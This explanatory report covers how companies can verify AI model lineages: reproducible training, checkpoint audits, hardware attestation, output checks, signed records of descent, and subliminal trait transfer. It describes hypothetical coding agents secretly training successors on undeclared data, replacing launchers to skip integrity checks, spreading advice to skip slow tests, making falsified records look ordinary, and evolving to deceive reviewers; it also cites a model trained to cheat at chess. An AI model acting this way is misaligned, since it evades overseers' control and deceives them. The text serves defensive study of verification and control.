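The overhead for a whole training step depends on the model and the length of the texts. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured overheads of 13 to 50 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17 to 77 percent for one with 1.5 billion. With this overhead, they repeated 2,100 training steps of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. Repeating the steps required the same type of GPU and the same software as the original training.

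Getting the same bits on different hardware takes much more computing time. Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained a language model called Open-1B so that anyone could repeat any step of its training on an ordinary computer. It has 1.6 billion parameters, and training took 29.5 days on 48 data-centre GPUs. Their method ran at about a fifth of the speed of standard, well-optimized software on the same machines. The company therefore trained Open-1B on much less text than comparable models, and it scores lower than they do on tests.

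Reinforcement learning complicates this further because the model learns from answers it writes during training, so text generation has to be repeatable as well as the changes to the weights. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), deterministic text generation had an overhead of about 61.5 percent when Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated it in September 2025. A second team cut this to about 34 percent and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning. vLLM's documentation page *Reproducibility* now gives the settings for doing this on a small model.

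Companies also have a reason besides security to pay for repeatable training. Hardware or software faults can corrupt a training run without anyone noticing for weeks. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, compares two runs bit by bit to find the first operation where they differ. If developers adopt deterministic training to find bugs, checking where a model came from will take less extra work.

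### Checking a run from its checkpoints

Repeating an entire training run takes at least as much computation as the original. A verifier can repeat selected parts instead if the trainer saves checkpoints during the run. Each checkpoint has to contain the weights, the optimizer's state (running averages that influence the next steps), the state of the random number generator and the position in the training data.

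Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint for every 100 steps of Open-1B and a hash for every step. An auditor loads a checkpoint, repeats the work of all 48 GPUs one after another in the original order, and compares the resulting hash with the published one. One ordinary computer can't repeat all 80,957 steps in a reasonable time, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different ones. The steps have to be divided among them, because if each volunteer picked a step at random, about 37 percent of the steps would still be unchecked after 80,957 checks. The routines that keep the order fixed are Gensyn's proprietary software, so auditors have to partly trust the company they are auditing.

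Repeating a random sample of the training run takes less work than repeating all of it. The trainer first commits to the records by publishing their hashes, and the verifier then chooses which parts to repeat. If the trainer knew the choice beforehand, it could do only those parts honestly. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of catching a trainer who fabricated a share *s* of the run's segments as at least 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ for *k* checks. If a tenth of the segments are fabricated, 20 checks find at least one with a probability of 88 percent. If one in a thousand is fabricated, the probability is only 2 percent.

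Random checks therefore work well against a contractor who skips much of the training to save money, but badly against an agent that wants to insert one hidden behaviour. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few training examples can be enough for that.

Xia and colleagues tried to raise the chance of catching a falsified record by checking the most suspicious training steps more often. Their system looks for sudden jumps in the model's error or in the size of its weight changes. In a trial with 100 training steps, the verifier caught a falsified record on the eighth of its ten planned checks. When the trainer cheated by running some steps at four times the agreed learning rate, this approach cut audit time by 49 to 67 percent. When the trainer skipped steps, which left no visible trace in that test, the audit took 38 percent longer than with random checking. An agent that knows which records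 look suspicious can also try to make its own look ordinary.

Plausible-looking records are poor evidence of how a model was trained. Nguyen and colleagues fabricated runs from genuine training statistics and found that none of the statistical tests they tried rated these runs as more unusual than honest ones. Only repeating the computation exposed them. An influential earlier method, Proof-of-Learning, repeated parts of the run but accepted approximate matches, and other researchers later constructed false records that passed its checks using less computation than honest training.

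Approximate checks have improved since then. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) runs the same training on different GPUs, measures how far the gradients of honest runs differ, and rejects anything outside that range. None of the tested attacks succeeded, including one designed to stay within the range while changing particular answers. The system added 14.3 percent computational overhead and did not need deterministic training, which makes it a reasonable choice for a company that has to use whatever GPUs are available. But it detects only cheating that shows up in the gradients and does not cover attacks on the optimizer's stored state. Checking for an exact match has the advantage that it doesn't require anticipating the attack.

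### Rebuilding an agent's successor

Suppose the coding agent fine-tunes a successor on 5,000 examples of its past repairs. It submits the examples, the training settings and the finished weights to the company. If it secretly trained the successor on 50 more examples, the company's rebuild from the declared inputs will almost certainly have different weights, and the hashes won't match. The company can detect the change without knowing what the extra examples were for. Both training runs must be deterministic and use matching hardware, or a successor trained only on the declared examples would also fail the check.

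The company could avoid one of the two training runs by not letting the agent train anything. The agent would submit only the examples and settings, and a server outside its control would train the successor and send it for signing. Nobody would then need to compare bits unless the company also suspected the server, in which case a second, independent rebuild would check the server's output, as it does for Debian's packages.

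In either case the launcher has to wait for the result, because an altered successor could start copying itself before anyone noticed a mismatch. A public audit like Open-1B's usually comes after the release, so it can expose an undeclared change but can't stop the first copies from running. When a rebuild would take too long or the matching hardware is unavailable, a signed report from the training machine's hardware could be used instead.

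A successful rebuild shows that the weights follow from the declared inputs, but those inputs may be harmful. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that seem safe and misbehave only after quantization. Liu and Tsai point out that an honest rebuild would reproduce the harmful file exactly. Xia and colleagues likewise treat harmful training data that the trainer has declared as out of scope. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, although the auditor learns exactly which data went into the model.

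If 200 of the coding agent's 5,000 examples show an agent skipping slow tests, the successor will probably learn to skip them too. It may then record its own repairs as examples and train the next agent on them. Every rebuild in this lineage would match, because the trait is in the declared data. Someone therefore has to judge the examples before the company approves the successor.

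## Attesting what is running

The checks on weights and rebuilt models all rely on the launcher to refuse files that don't match the signed manifest. But the launcher is also a file on disk, and if the coding agent replaced it with a version that skips the check, every altered copy would start without an error. Remote attestation addresses this weakness by having the computer's hardware sign a report of the software it has loaded. A verifier on another machine then decides how to respond to the report.

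### From the chip to a signed report

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, describe a general architecture for remote attestation called RATS, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It has three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises this evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to grant access. One machine can fill the last two roles. At the software company, a guarded server called the key service does both, and the attester is any server that wants to run a new copy of the agent. Attestation then takes six steps:

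1. The chip maker builds a secret key into the chip, along with start-up code that other software can't change. Engineers call this the hardware root of trust.
2. The start-up code hashes the next piece of software before running it. That software hashes the one after it, and so on up to the launcher.
3. The key service sends the server a random number.
4. The server's hardware signs a report that contains the random number and the hashes.
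5. The key service checks the signature and the random number, and compares the hashes with approved values.
6. If everything matches, the key service releases a decryption key or a permission.

A single number in a protected register can record the whole chain of hashes. The register starts at 0, and software can't set it directly. For each new component, the machine hashes a list of the component's hash and the register's current value, then stores the result in the register. Suppose the firmware (the software built into the hardware), the operating system and the launcher have the hashes 9, 14 and 5. With the toy hash function, the register goes from 0 to 9, then to 14 + 2 × 9 = 32, and then to 3, the remainder when 5 + 2 × 32 = 69 is divided by 33. If the agent has altered the operating system so that its hash is 15, the register ends at 5 instead of 3. The altered system can't hide this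 because the firmware recorded its hash before starting it.

The random number prevents a server from sending an old report. A dishonest server might instead forward an honest server's new report. Omega, a system that Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) present in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, prevents this by including the hash of a fresh public key in the report. The two sides use that key to encrypt what follows, so a server that only forwards the report can't read the reply. The researchers used automated proof software to show that only a genuine Omega system can pass this check, provided that the hardware works correctly.

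### What a GPU's report covers

Confidential computing uses hardware to isolate a program's memory from whoever operates the machine. It originally protected only the CPU, but NVIDIA extended it to GPUs with its Hopper generation, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). The current Vera Rubin NVL72 covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection between them.

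*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Hopper GPU proves its state. The GPU signs its report with a key that it creates at start-up, and a second key inside the device certifies the first. The verifier checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked, then downloads NVIDIA's signed list of approved measurements for that firmware and driver version and compares them with those in the report.

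In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes loading a modified version of the driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU. The GPU still passed attestation. A reply explained that the GPU's report covers its permanent settings and its firmware, including firmware that the driver loads, but not the driver itself. The CPU's report has to cover the driver.

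The model's weights aren't on this list either, so a GPU could pass while running an altered model. The launcher still has to hash the weights, and the CPU's report has to show that the launcher is the approved one.

Attestation can also reject healthy machines. Some Hopper GPUs failed attestation after a repair feature permanently switched off faulty memory channels, which changed the measurements. NVIDIA explained that this wasn't a security problem and that older drivers didn't recognise the repair as legitimate. False rejections are more likely in a large rack. If each of a rack's 108 chips had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrongly rejected, about 10 percent of racks would fail, and their operators would be tempted to loosen the check.

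### Admitting a new copy

Suppose the company encrypts the agent's weights and only the key service holds the decryption key. When the agent asks for another copy, a server starts a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment with its own operating system. The machine contains the approved driver and launcher but no readable weights. The key service sends a random number, and the CPU and GPU return their reports. If both reports match the expected values, the key service sends the launcher the decryption key.

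The launcher then decrypts the weights and hashes them along with the scaffold and the company's standing prompt. It sends these hashes in a second signed report. If the hashes match the currently approved version, the key service issues two permits that expire after an hour. One gives the copy access to the network, and the other lets it request further copies.

Birkholz and colleagues list a similar use, in which a manufacturer releases a model, or the key to an encrypted one, only to devices that pass attestation. Unlike with an ordinary check, a launcher gains nothing by skipping this one, because it gets the key only after sending a valid report. Freitas and Merkle's activation key for nanomachines worked on the same principle, but here the key stays outside the machine until the check has passed.

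The company can't take back a decryption key after releasing it. If the agent obtained the key, it could decrypt the weights on a machine that makes no checks. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read sensitive data. Their system therefore measures each application separately before giving it keys, and disables the functions that could copy its memory. Permits carry less risk than keys because they expire, and because the network and scheduler enforce them from outside the copy.

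These checks take seconds. Schambach and colleagues took an average of 1.16 seconds to attest an Intel-based virtual machine and its GPU, and another 0.015 seconds to attest the application. The verifier ran on the same computer, and the software skipped some checks that it couldn't yet perform on their hardware. Bodea and colleagues needed 25.5 seconds in total: 8.3 for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Their prototype lacked two parts of the design, the hardware isolation between privilege levels and the measured start-up.

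Running a model in confidential mode can add more overhead than attesting it. On an H200 GPU, Schambach and colleagues measured a throughput overhead of 63 percent at worst and 35 percent at best. Encrypting data sent between the CPU and the GPU causes most of this, so the overhead shrinks when the GPU handles many requests at once. Bodea and colleagues found a difference of less than 3 percent, but they sent only one request per second, which probably left the GPU idle some of the time. Even then, the wait for the first token rose from 23 to 32 milliseconds.

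Companies can already buy most of the parts needed to protect an agent from end to end. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 18 percent of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57 percent were testing it. The paper found no widely established system that combines the parts.

### What stays out of the measurement

A measurement made at start-up can include only what exists then. For the coding agent, that means the firmware, operating system, driver, launcher, weights, scaffold and standing prompt. It doesn't include the agent's later conversations, the documents it retrieves or the files it writes. Forough and colleagues note that external storage, search services and tools are usually outside the protected boundary or only partly inside it.

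Omega also hashes each request and result and adds them to a signed report, which takes about 0.2 seconds. This lets the company detect any later change to the record. But nobody can approve a conversation's hash in advance, because nobody knows what the conversation will contain. If a copy reads the line about skipping slow tests, the report will contain a correct hash of the text, but the hash won't show that the advice is bad.

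Some attestation systems deliberately leave the agent unmeasured. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to let developers prove that a safety filter checked an agent's answer without revealing how the agent works. The hardware measures the filter and the program around it, but not the developer's agent, which loads afterwards. The system detected all 210 simulated attempts to alter the filter, the attestation report or the answer. Running inside the protected environment made responses and filtering 25 to 38 percent slower, and each report took another 98 milliseconds.

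Proof that a filter ran doesn't show that an answer is safe, since one of the filters Jin and colleagues used caught only 54 percent of unsafe content. The unmeasured agent might also bypass the filter if it can run commands inside the protected environment, so they suggest letting developers load only prompts there. A coding agent has to run commands, which is another reason for the company to put its tools on a separate machine.

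### Changes after the report

The random number proves that the hardware signed the report recently, but the hashes in it may have been taken at start-up, hours earlier. The machine may also change immediately after signing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) therefore treats a passing report as evidence of how a system was launched. Isolation doesn't solve this problem, because it protects a virtual machine only from software outside it. *RealmEye* (2026) describes how an attacker who breaks in through the network could tamper with a model's results and hide the activity. The coding agent would already be inside if its tools ran in that virtual machine.

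This gap matters less for evolution than for ordinary security. If a copy rewrites its own scaffold after passing the check, the change may do harm while that copy runs, but it disappears when the copy shuts down. The copy can't pass the change on through the company's servers, which build every new copy from the approved files and measure it again. To make the change heritable, the agent would have to put it into something that nobody measures, such as its notes, or start a copy on a machine that doesn't require a report.

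The company can limit the harm by restarting copies often. If each restart takes the 25.5 seconds that Omega needed for attestation, restarting every hour takes up 0.7 percent of a copy's time, and restarting every five minutes takes up 8.5 percent. Reusing stored measurements would save most of this time, but the check would miss any change made since then. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a watchdog, a protected timer that restarts a machine if it stops receiving fresh results showing that the machine is healthy, so an agent gains little by refusing to answer.

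The size of the weights makes them harder to measure again without a restart. Hashing them in the GPU's own memory would help, but Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation of the hashing as a future capability, since it depends on a direct protected link between Intel's virtual machines and the GPU. NVIDIA's GPUs didn't yet support this link when Schambach and colleagues tested them.

Watching an agent's actions takes far fewer resources. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system built for agents on scientific supercomputers. AEGIS records which files an agent opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts, and signs regular reports of these actions. A central verifier compares the reports with a list of what the agent's task permits, and can slow the agent down, cut off its file access, suspend it or shut it down.

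| Time between reports | Median time to detect an attack | Verifier's CPU use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.44% |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.039% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% |

AEGIS detected all four types of attack in all three trials of each. Detection took half the reporting interval because every attack began midway between two reports. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, but the sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7 percent.

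At the one-second setting, between 50 and 519 bytes left the system before AEGIS detected the attack. That is a tiny fraction of a 140-gigabyte model, but enough for an instruction like "Skip the slow tests", which takes up only 19 bytes. The agent wouldn't need to act quickly either, because it is permitted to write to its own notes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system offers no protection where the list of permitted actions is too broad.

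### When the hardware can't be trusted

All of these checks depend on secrets inside a chip. Researchers with physical access to servers have broken trusted hardware from more than one manufacturer, in some cases well enough to forge reports. Intel and AMD both exclude such physical attacks from the threats their confidential-computing products are meant to prevent. Bodea and colleagues also exclude them, along with attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

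Some flaws don't require physical access. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) mentions StackWarp, a vulnerability disclosed in 2026 that affects five generations of AMD processors and can break the integrity of a confidential virtual machine. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, so the key service should also reject machines that haven't installed those updates.

Someone who extracted the signing key from one server's chip could forge reports that make altered copies on many other machines look like approved copies on that server. The company can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from servers that it owns and keeps in a locked building. Birkholz and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction because physical possession of a device makes several attacks possible. The key service can also check whether one server's key is being used for more copies than that server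 could hold. A coding agent can't open a server itself, so a physical attack would need a human accomplice. Attestation is therefore much stronger in the company's own data centre than on hardware that strangers control.

### Checking a model by its outputs

A company that rents its model from a provider may not receive hardware reports, but it can still test whether the provider's answers look like those of the expected model. *AI Identity* (2026) contrasts attestation, which shows that an agent is running particular code in a trusted environment, with SVIP, which ties an output to a particular model.

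The simplest version compares the provider's answers with those of a trusted reference copy. Because the answers vary at random, a single one is weak evidence. Suppose the approved model answers "yes" to a test question 70 percent of the time and a substitute does so 60 percent of the time. The company would need about 240 answers to limit its errors to wrongly rejecting about one approved model in 20 and wrongly accepting about one substitute in 20. If it tested a thousand approved copies this way, it would reject about 50 of them.

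Those error rates apply only to a substitute that behaves differently on the test question. If an altered model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, then 240 randomly chosen prompts have only a 2.4 percent chance of including one that triggers the misbehavior. A hash would reject the same model every time. Comparing outputs is therefore a reasonable way to detect a provider's switch to a cheaper model, but it would probably miss a variant that behaves normally almost all the time.

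Secret test inputs make such checks harder to evade. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for phones and other devices whose protected memory is too small for a whole model. The manufacturer slightly adjusts each layer of the model so that that layer's outputs on secret inputs encode a known string of bits. While the model runs, the protected part of the chip regularly tests a few randomly chosen layers and blocks the model if any bit is wrong.

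The chance of missing a change depends on how many layers each round tests. If someone has replaced one of 32 layers and each round tests four, each round has a 28/32, or 87.5 percent, chance of missing it. The chance that every round misses it falls below 1 percent after 35 rounds. Zhang and colleagues suggest intervals of 50 to 500 tokens, so 35 rounds would take between 1,750 and 17,500 tokens.

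This calculation assumes that a test of the replaced layer always fails. That is likely if someone has installed a different model, which is the threat Zhang and colleagues had in mind. But an agent that changes only a few weights may leave every bit of the hidden string intact, and the altered model would then pass any number of rounds.

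## Successors that are trained to differ

A hash can confirm that a file is the approved one, but it can't show whether a new file should be approved. The toy model with the weights 12, 7, 30 and 5 has the hash 4. Suppose fine-tuning that works as intended changes the first weight to 13, so the hash becomes 5. Fine-tuning on tampered data instead changes the second weight to 8, so the hash becomes 6. Neither hash matches the original, and the size of the difference doesn't show which change was intended. If the company wants its coding agent to improve, it has to base approval on something other than a matching hash.

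### Records of descent

The company can sign a record of how each successor was made. The record contains hashes of the parent's weights, the training data, the training settings and the finished weights, along with the successor's test results. It also contains the hash of the parent's record, so the records form a chain back to the founder. If anyone changed an old record, its hash would no longer match the one in the next record. The launcher can check 20 generations in a moment because it reads only the records, not the old weight files.

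*Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI* (Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh, 2026) proposes cryptographic attestation for a model's whole supply chain, to defend against malicious add-on files as well as altered weights.

A valid record doesn't show that the training examples were harmless, and its test results describe the successor's behaviour only on those tests.

The chain is most useful after something has gone wrong. If the company learns that someone contaminated the training data of generation 7, it can look up every descendant of that generation and have the launcher block them all, while the other branches keep running.

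### Adapters, merges and taught models

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each successor is a new 140-gigabyte file. Many developers train a small adapter instead. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a layer's original weights W₀ fixed and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

In a layer with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, W₀ holds about 67 million weights. B has 8,192 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 8,192 columns, where r is the adapter's rank. α sets the strength of the correction. At rank 1, A and B together contain 16,384 numbers, but their product adjusts all 67 million weights.

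Adapters suit integrity checks because only the adapter is new, so the launcher can still compare the original weights with the founder's hash. But even a small adapter can change behaviour a lot. The company should also sign each combination of adapters it intends to load, since testing each adapter alone doesn't show how they behave together.

Merging combines the weights of finished models, for example by averaging them. The successor has two or more parents, and its record must list all their hashes and the proportions of the mix. A second machine can easily repeat the arithmetic to check the result. If one parent later proves faulty, the company has to revoke the merged model too.

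A successor trained on its parent's output is harder to trace. It may share no weights with the parent, as in Hintze's teaching experiment, in which case comparing the two files would not show that they are related. The record therefore has to identify the model that wrote the training text, along with the prompt and notes in its context.

### Small steps that add up

Small differences in behaviour can add up over generations, as they can when a verifier accepts approximate rebuilds. If the company scores every agent from 0 to 100 on how often it misleads reviewers, and lets each successor differ from its parent by at most 1 point, the lineage can move 20 points in 20 generations. If each step is equally likely to be 1 point up or 1 point down, many steps cancel, and the typical distance from the founder after 20 generations is √20, or about 4.5 points.

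Comparing every successor with the founder instead keeps the difference within 1 point, but only for the behaviours that the company measures, and it requires precise measurements. If an agent passes about half of its test tasks, chance alone typically moves its score by 2.5 points with 400 tasks and by half a point with 10,000. The company would apply the limit only to behaviours it wants to preserve, because a coding agent held within 1 point of the founder's coding ability could hardly improve.

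Whether changes cancel out or add up over generations depends on how the successors are trained. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave language models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, and had each model write the training data for the next. When every generation started again from the original weights, so that only the text carried over, the traits mostly faded or held steady. The trait grew by 15 points or more out of 100 in only 12 of the 270 trials in which the models wrote free-form documents. Growth was also sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one case with 24 starting examples, the optimism increased until the model answered almost entirely in emojis, but with 26 examples it had nearly vanished by the sixth round.

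Preference training shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely. With this method, by contrast, traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues always preferred the newest model's answers to the original model's and continued each round from the previous round's weights. Restarting from the original weights mostly stopped the growth.

The software company could therefore limit accumulated change by training every successor from the founder instead of from the latest generation. Successors would then inherit changes mainly through their training data, so someone would have to inspect it.

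### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A reviewer could delete every training example in which the agent skips a slow test. Experiments on "subliminal learning", an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, suggest that this may not be enough. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a prompt saying that it loves cats.
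2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student, which is another copy of the same model, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the cat far more frequently than it did before, although its training data contained only numbers.

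The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in the original experiments. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer between different models.

A model with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Its answer to a number question is the sum of the weights, and its liking for cats is the first weight. The base model has the weights 1 and 1. Training the teacher to like cats changes them to 3 and 2, which also raises its number answer from 2 to 5. Training a student with the same base to answer 5 raises each weight by 1.5, so its liking for cats goes from 1 to 2.5. A student with a different base starts with the weights 0 and 6. Its answer must fall from 6 to 5, so training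 lowers each weight by 0.5, and its liking for cats falls from 0 to -0.5.

Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if the student starts from the teacher's original weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's output can't move the student away from what the teacher learned, whatever the data are about. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the proof covers only a single step, so it doesn't guarantee the same result over a long training run.

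### How far the effect reaches

Nief and colleagues considered the effect fragile. In their tests it appeared only at some adapter ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50 percent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 13 percent without it.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) corrected part of this account in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* by choosing the best learning rate for each adapter rank. Students with the smallest adapters then picked up the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. Feng and colleagues suspect that restricted training favours simple solutions, and a general preference for cats may be a simpler way to reproduce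 the numbers than memorising them.

Full fine-tuning isn't a dependable safeguard, though. Feng and colleagues found that more unique data strengthens the transfer, and that full fine-tuning mainly needs far more of this data. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without low-rank adapters when researchers instil the trait through steering, which adds a fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations.

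Dubiński and colleagues also passed on more worrying traits than animal preferences. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess, for example by overwriting the board. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the untrained model.

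In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the finished text. Ordinary text was enough to pass on an ability to count letters. Training on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised a student's accuracy from 27 to 60 percent in the best setup, while training on the original model's answers did not improve it.

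A trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports experiments with 30 colour traits, in which transfer clustered among similar traits and was sometimes stronger for a different trait than for the teacher's own. Nief and colleagues also noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine. A test that checks only for the parent's exact trait could miss a variant.

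### Ten generations of numbers

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed such a trait through successive generations of models. They trained a teacher to prefer owls, trained a fresh copy of the base model on numbers the teacher generated, and repeated this step up to the tenth generation. In three lineages, the teachers mentioned owls every time they were asked for an animal. The first students did so in 55.6 percent of their answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The base model never mentioned owls in 300 attempts.

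After the first step, the rate fell by about 10 percent per generation on average, which is too slow to offset much selection. For example, the line about slow tests still spread when a tenth of its carriers' copies lost it. However, the three lineages weren't a random sample. Vo and colleagues picked two of the teachers because most of their output passed the numbers-only filter.

The tests could also miss the trait completely. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation mentioned no owls, but its internal activations were still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. When they added a student's shift to the untouched base model, that model began to mention owls, even without the system prompt. The company should therefore test a successor under several prompts, including the one from its training.

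### Inspecting the training data

The coding agent's situation resembles these experiments. It writes its repair examples with advice to skip slow tests in its notes, much as the teacher writes numbers with a prompt about cats, and its successor starts from the same weights. Deleting the examples that mention slow tests might still leave a weaker signal of that advice in the rest.

A careful reader may miss that signal. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) took paraphrases of ordinary text written by a teacher model with a favourite animal, and filtered them strictly for faithfulness to the original. Training on the paraphrases still raised student models' preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference transferred even when the text contradicted it.

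Statistical inspection is more promising. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) searches for the prompt that best explains a set of training data. The method first finds a prompt, made of numbers instead of words, that makes the base model most likely to write that data. It then asks the model to put this prompt into words and keeps the sentences that predict the data best. For number sequences from teacher models with a preference for one of four animals, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal, while several common prompt-search methods never did.

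The company could run this method on its 5,000 repair examples and check whether any recovered prompt is about skipping tests. The mathematical argument behind the method assumes that the trait came from a prompt, so a trait in the parent's weights might be harder to find. If the successor is an adapter, the company can also examine the finished file. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify acquired traits from the adapter without the training data.

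Controlling who writes the examples is simpler. A fresh copy of the founder with empty notes can't pass on advice it has never read, though it can still pass on the founder's own faults. Examples from a different base model would probably transfer less. In either case, the record of descent has to show where the data came from, because this may not be clear from the text.

### Family trees of public models

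On public model hubs, successors multiply without central approval. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub. One model in IBM's Granite family had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Only two of its 18 direct successors had successors of their own.

Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, including labels for each model's task, languages and licence. Models in the same family had more in common than random pairs did, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If mutations were random, siblings would resemble each other less than they resembled the parent, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a parent from its child. The siblings' changes were therefore biased in the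 same direction, and would tend to add up over generations instead of cancelling out.

Licences are a good example because they are supposed to be inherited. Among 320,065 parent-child pairs, 15 percent of the children had a different licence from their parent. Most changes were from restrictive terms to permissive ones, sometimes in apparent violation of the original licence. If every generation had an independent 15 percent chance of a change, 44 percent of lineages would keep their licence through five generations. The task label changed more often, in 23 percent of pairs.

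Documentation also shrank, with a parent's description on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30 percent of derived models had descriptions that mentioned automatic generation. This suggests that records of descent will be poorly kept if they are voluntary. A chain of signed records will stay intact only if a launcher or a hub rejects models that lack a signed record.

These figures describe labels that uploaders supply, not the models' behaviour. Some of the resemblance between siblings could come from tools that fill in the same labels automatically. Uploaders can also name the wrong parent or none, so the true family trees may differ from the recorded ones.

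### Approval as selection

An unsigned successor is not copied on the company's servers, so whoever decides what to sign also decides which variants reproduce, as a dog breeder does. This selects for whatever passes the tests.

Suppose the company trains ten candidates in each round and signs the one that reviewers score highest. The score is the sum of real coding skill and skill at misleading reviewers. Each skill varies independently among the candidates around the parent's level, with a standard deviation of 1 point, so the total has a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.2 points here. Half of that comes from each skill, so the signed agent is on average 1.1 points better than its parent at coding and 1.1 points better at misleading reviewers. After 20 rounds, the expected gain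 is about 22 points in each skill, if new candidates keep varying as much.

Every signature and record in this lineage would be valid, so checking them wouldn't expose the deception. Comparing successors with the founder wouldn't help either, unless the company could measure deception separately, in which case it could already have subtracted deception from the score.

### A model of self-designing AIs

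Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, asks where such a process ends. In biology, mutations are small and roughly reversible. Harris instead pictures an endless tree of possible programs, in which each program designs its successors and no lineage ever returns to an earlier design. Humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive. One generation follows from the last by this rule:

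yₘ(t + 1) = Σₙ Qₘₙ × fₙ × yₙ(t)

- yₙ(t) is the amount of program n in generation t.
- fₙ is the fitness of program n, meaning the computing power that humans allocate to its descendants.
- Qₘₙ is the probability that program n designs program m as its successor.

Fitness does not have to rise in this model, because every program might design a slightly worse one. Harris proves that fitness does rise to the highest reachable level if two further assumptions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and at least a fixed share of every program's offspring must be "locked" copies, which have the same fitness as the program and produce only more copies of themselves.

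Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and the locked share is one fifth. One group contains all locked copies with a fitness above 1.8, and a second group contains everything else. Any program in the second group with a fitness above 1.8 loses a fifth of its offspring to the locked group, so it adds at most 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 programs per generation to its own group. The other programs in the second group have a fitness of at most 1.8, so the group can't grow by more than a factor of 1.8 per generation. The descendants of a locked copy with a fitness of 1.9 multiply by 1.9 each generation, so the locked group eventually takes over. The same argument works for any threshold closer to 2.

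A perfect integrity check would produce locked copies. In a population that also contains new designs, these copies preserve the best design found so far, and selection can build on it.

Harris then splits fitness into a part from real capability and a part from deceiving human evaluators. If capability can contribute at most 1.5 and deception at most 0.5, only a program with the maximum of both reaches 2. As a population's average fitness approaches 2, the average contributions from capability and deception must therefore both approach their maximums.

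That conclusion depends on strong assumptions: deception and capability evolve independently, their contributions add up, and the programs don't communicate, merge or adapt to what humans do. Real evaluators would also catch some deceptive agents and refuse to sign them, which puts clumsy deception at a disadvantage. Undetected deception would still be an advantage, so better reviewing might slow the process or favour subtler agents.

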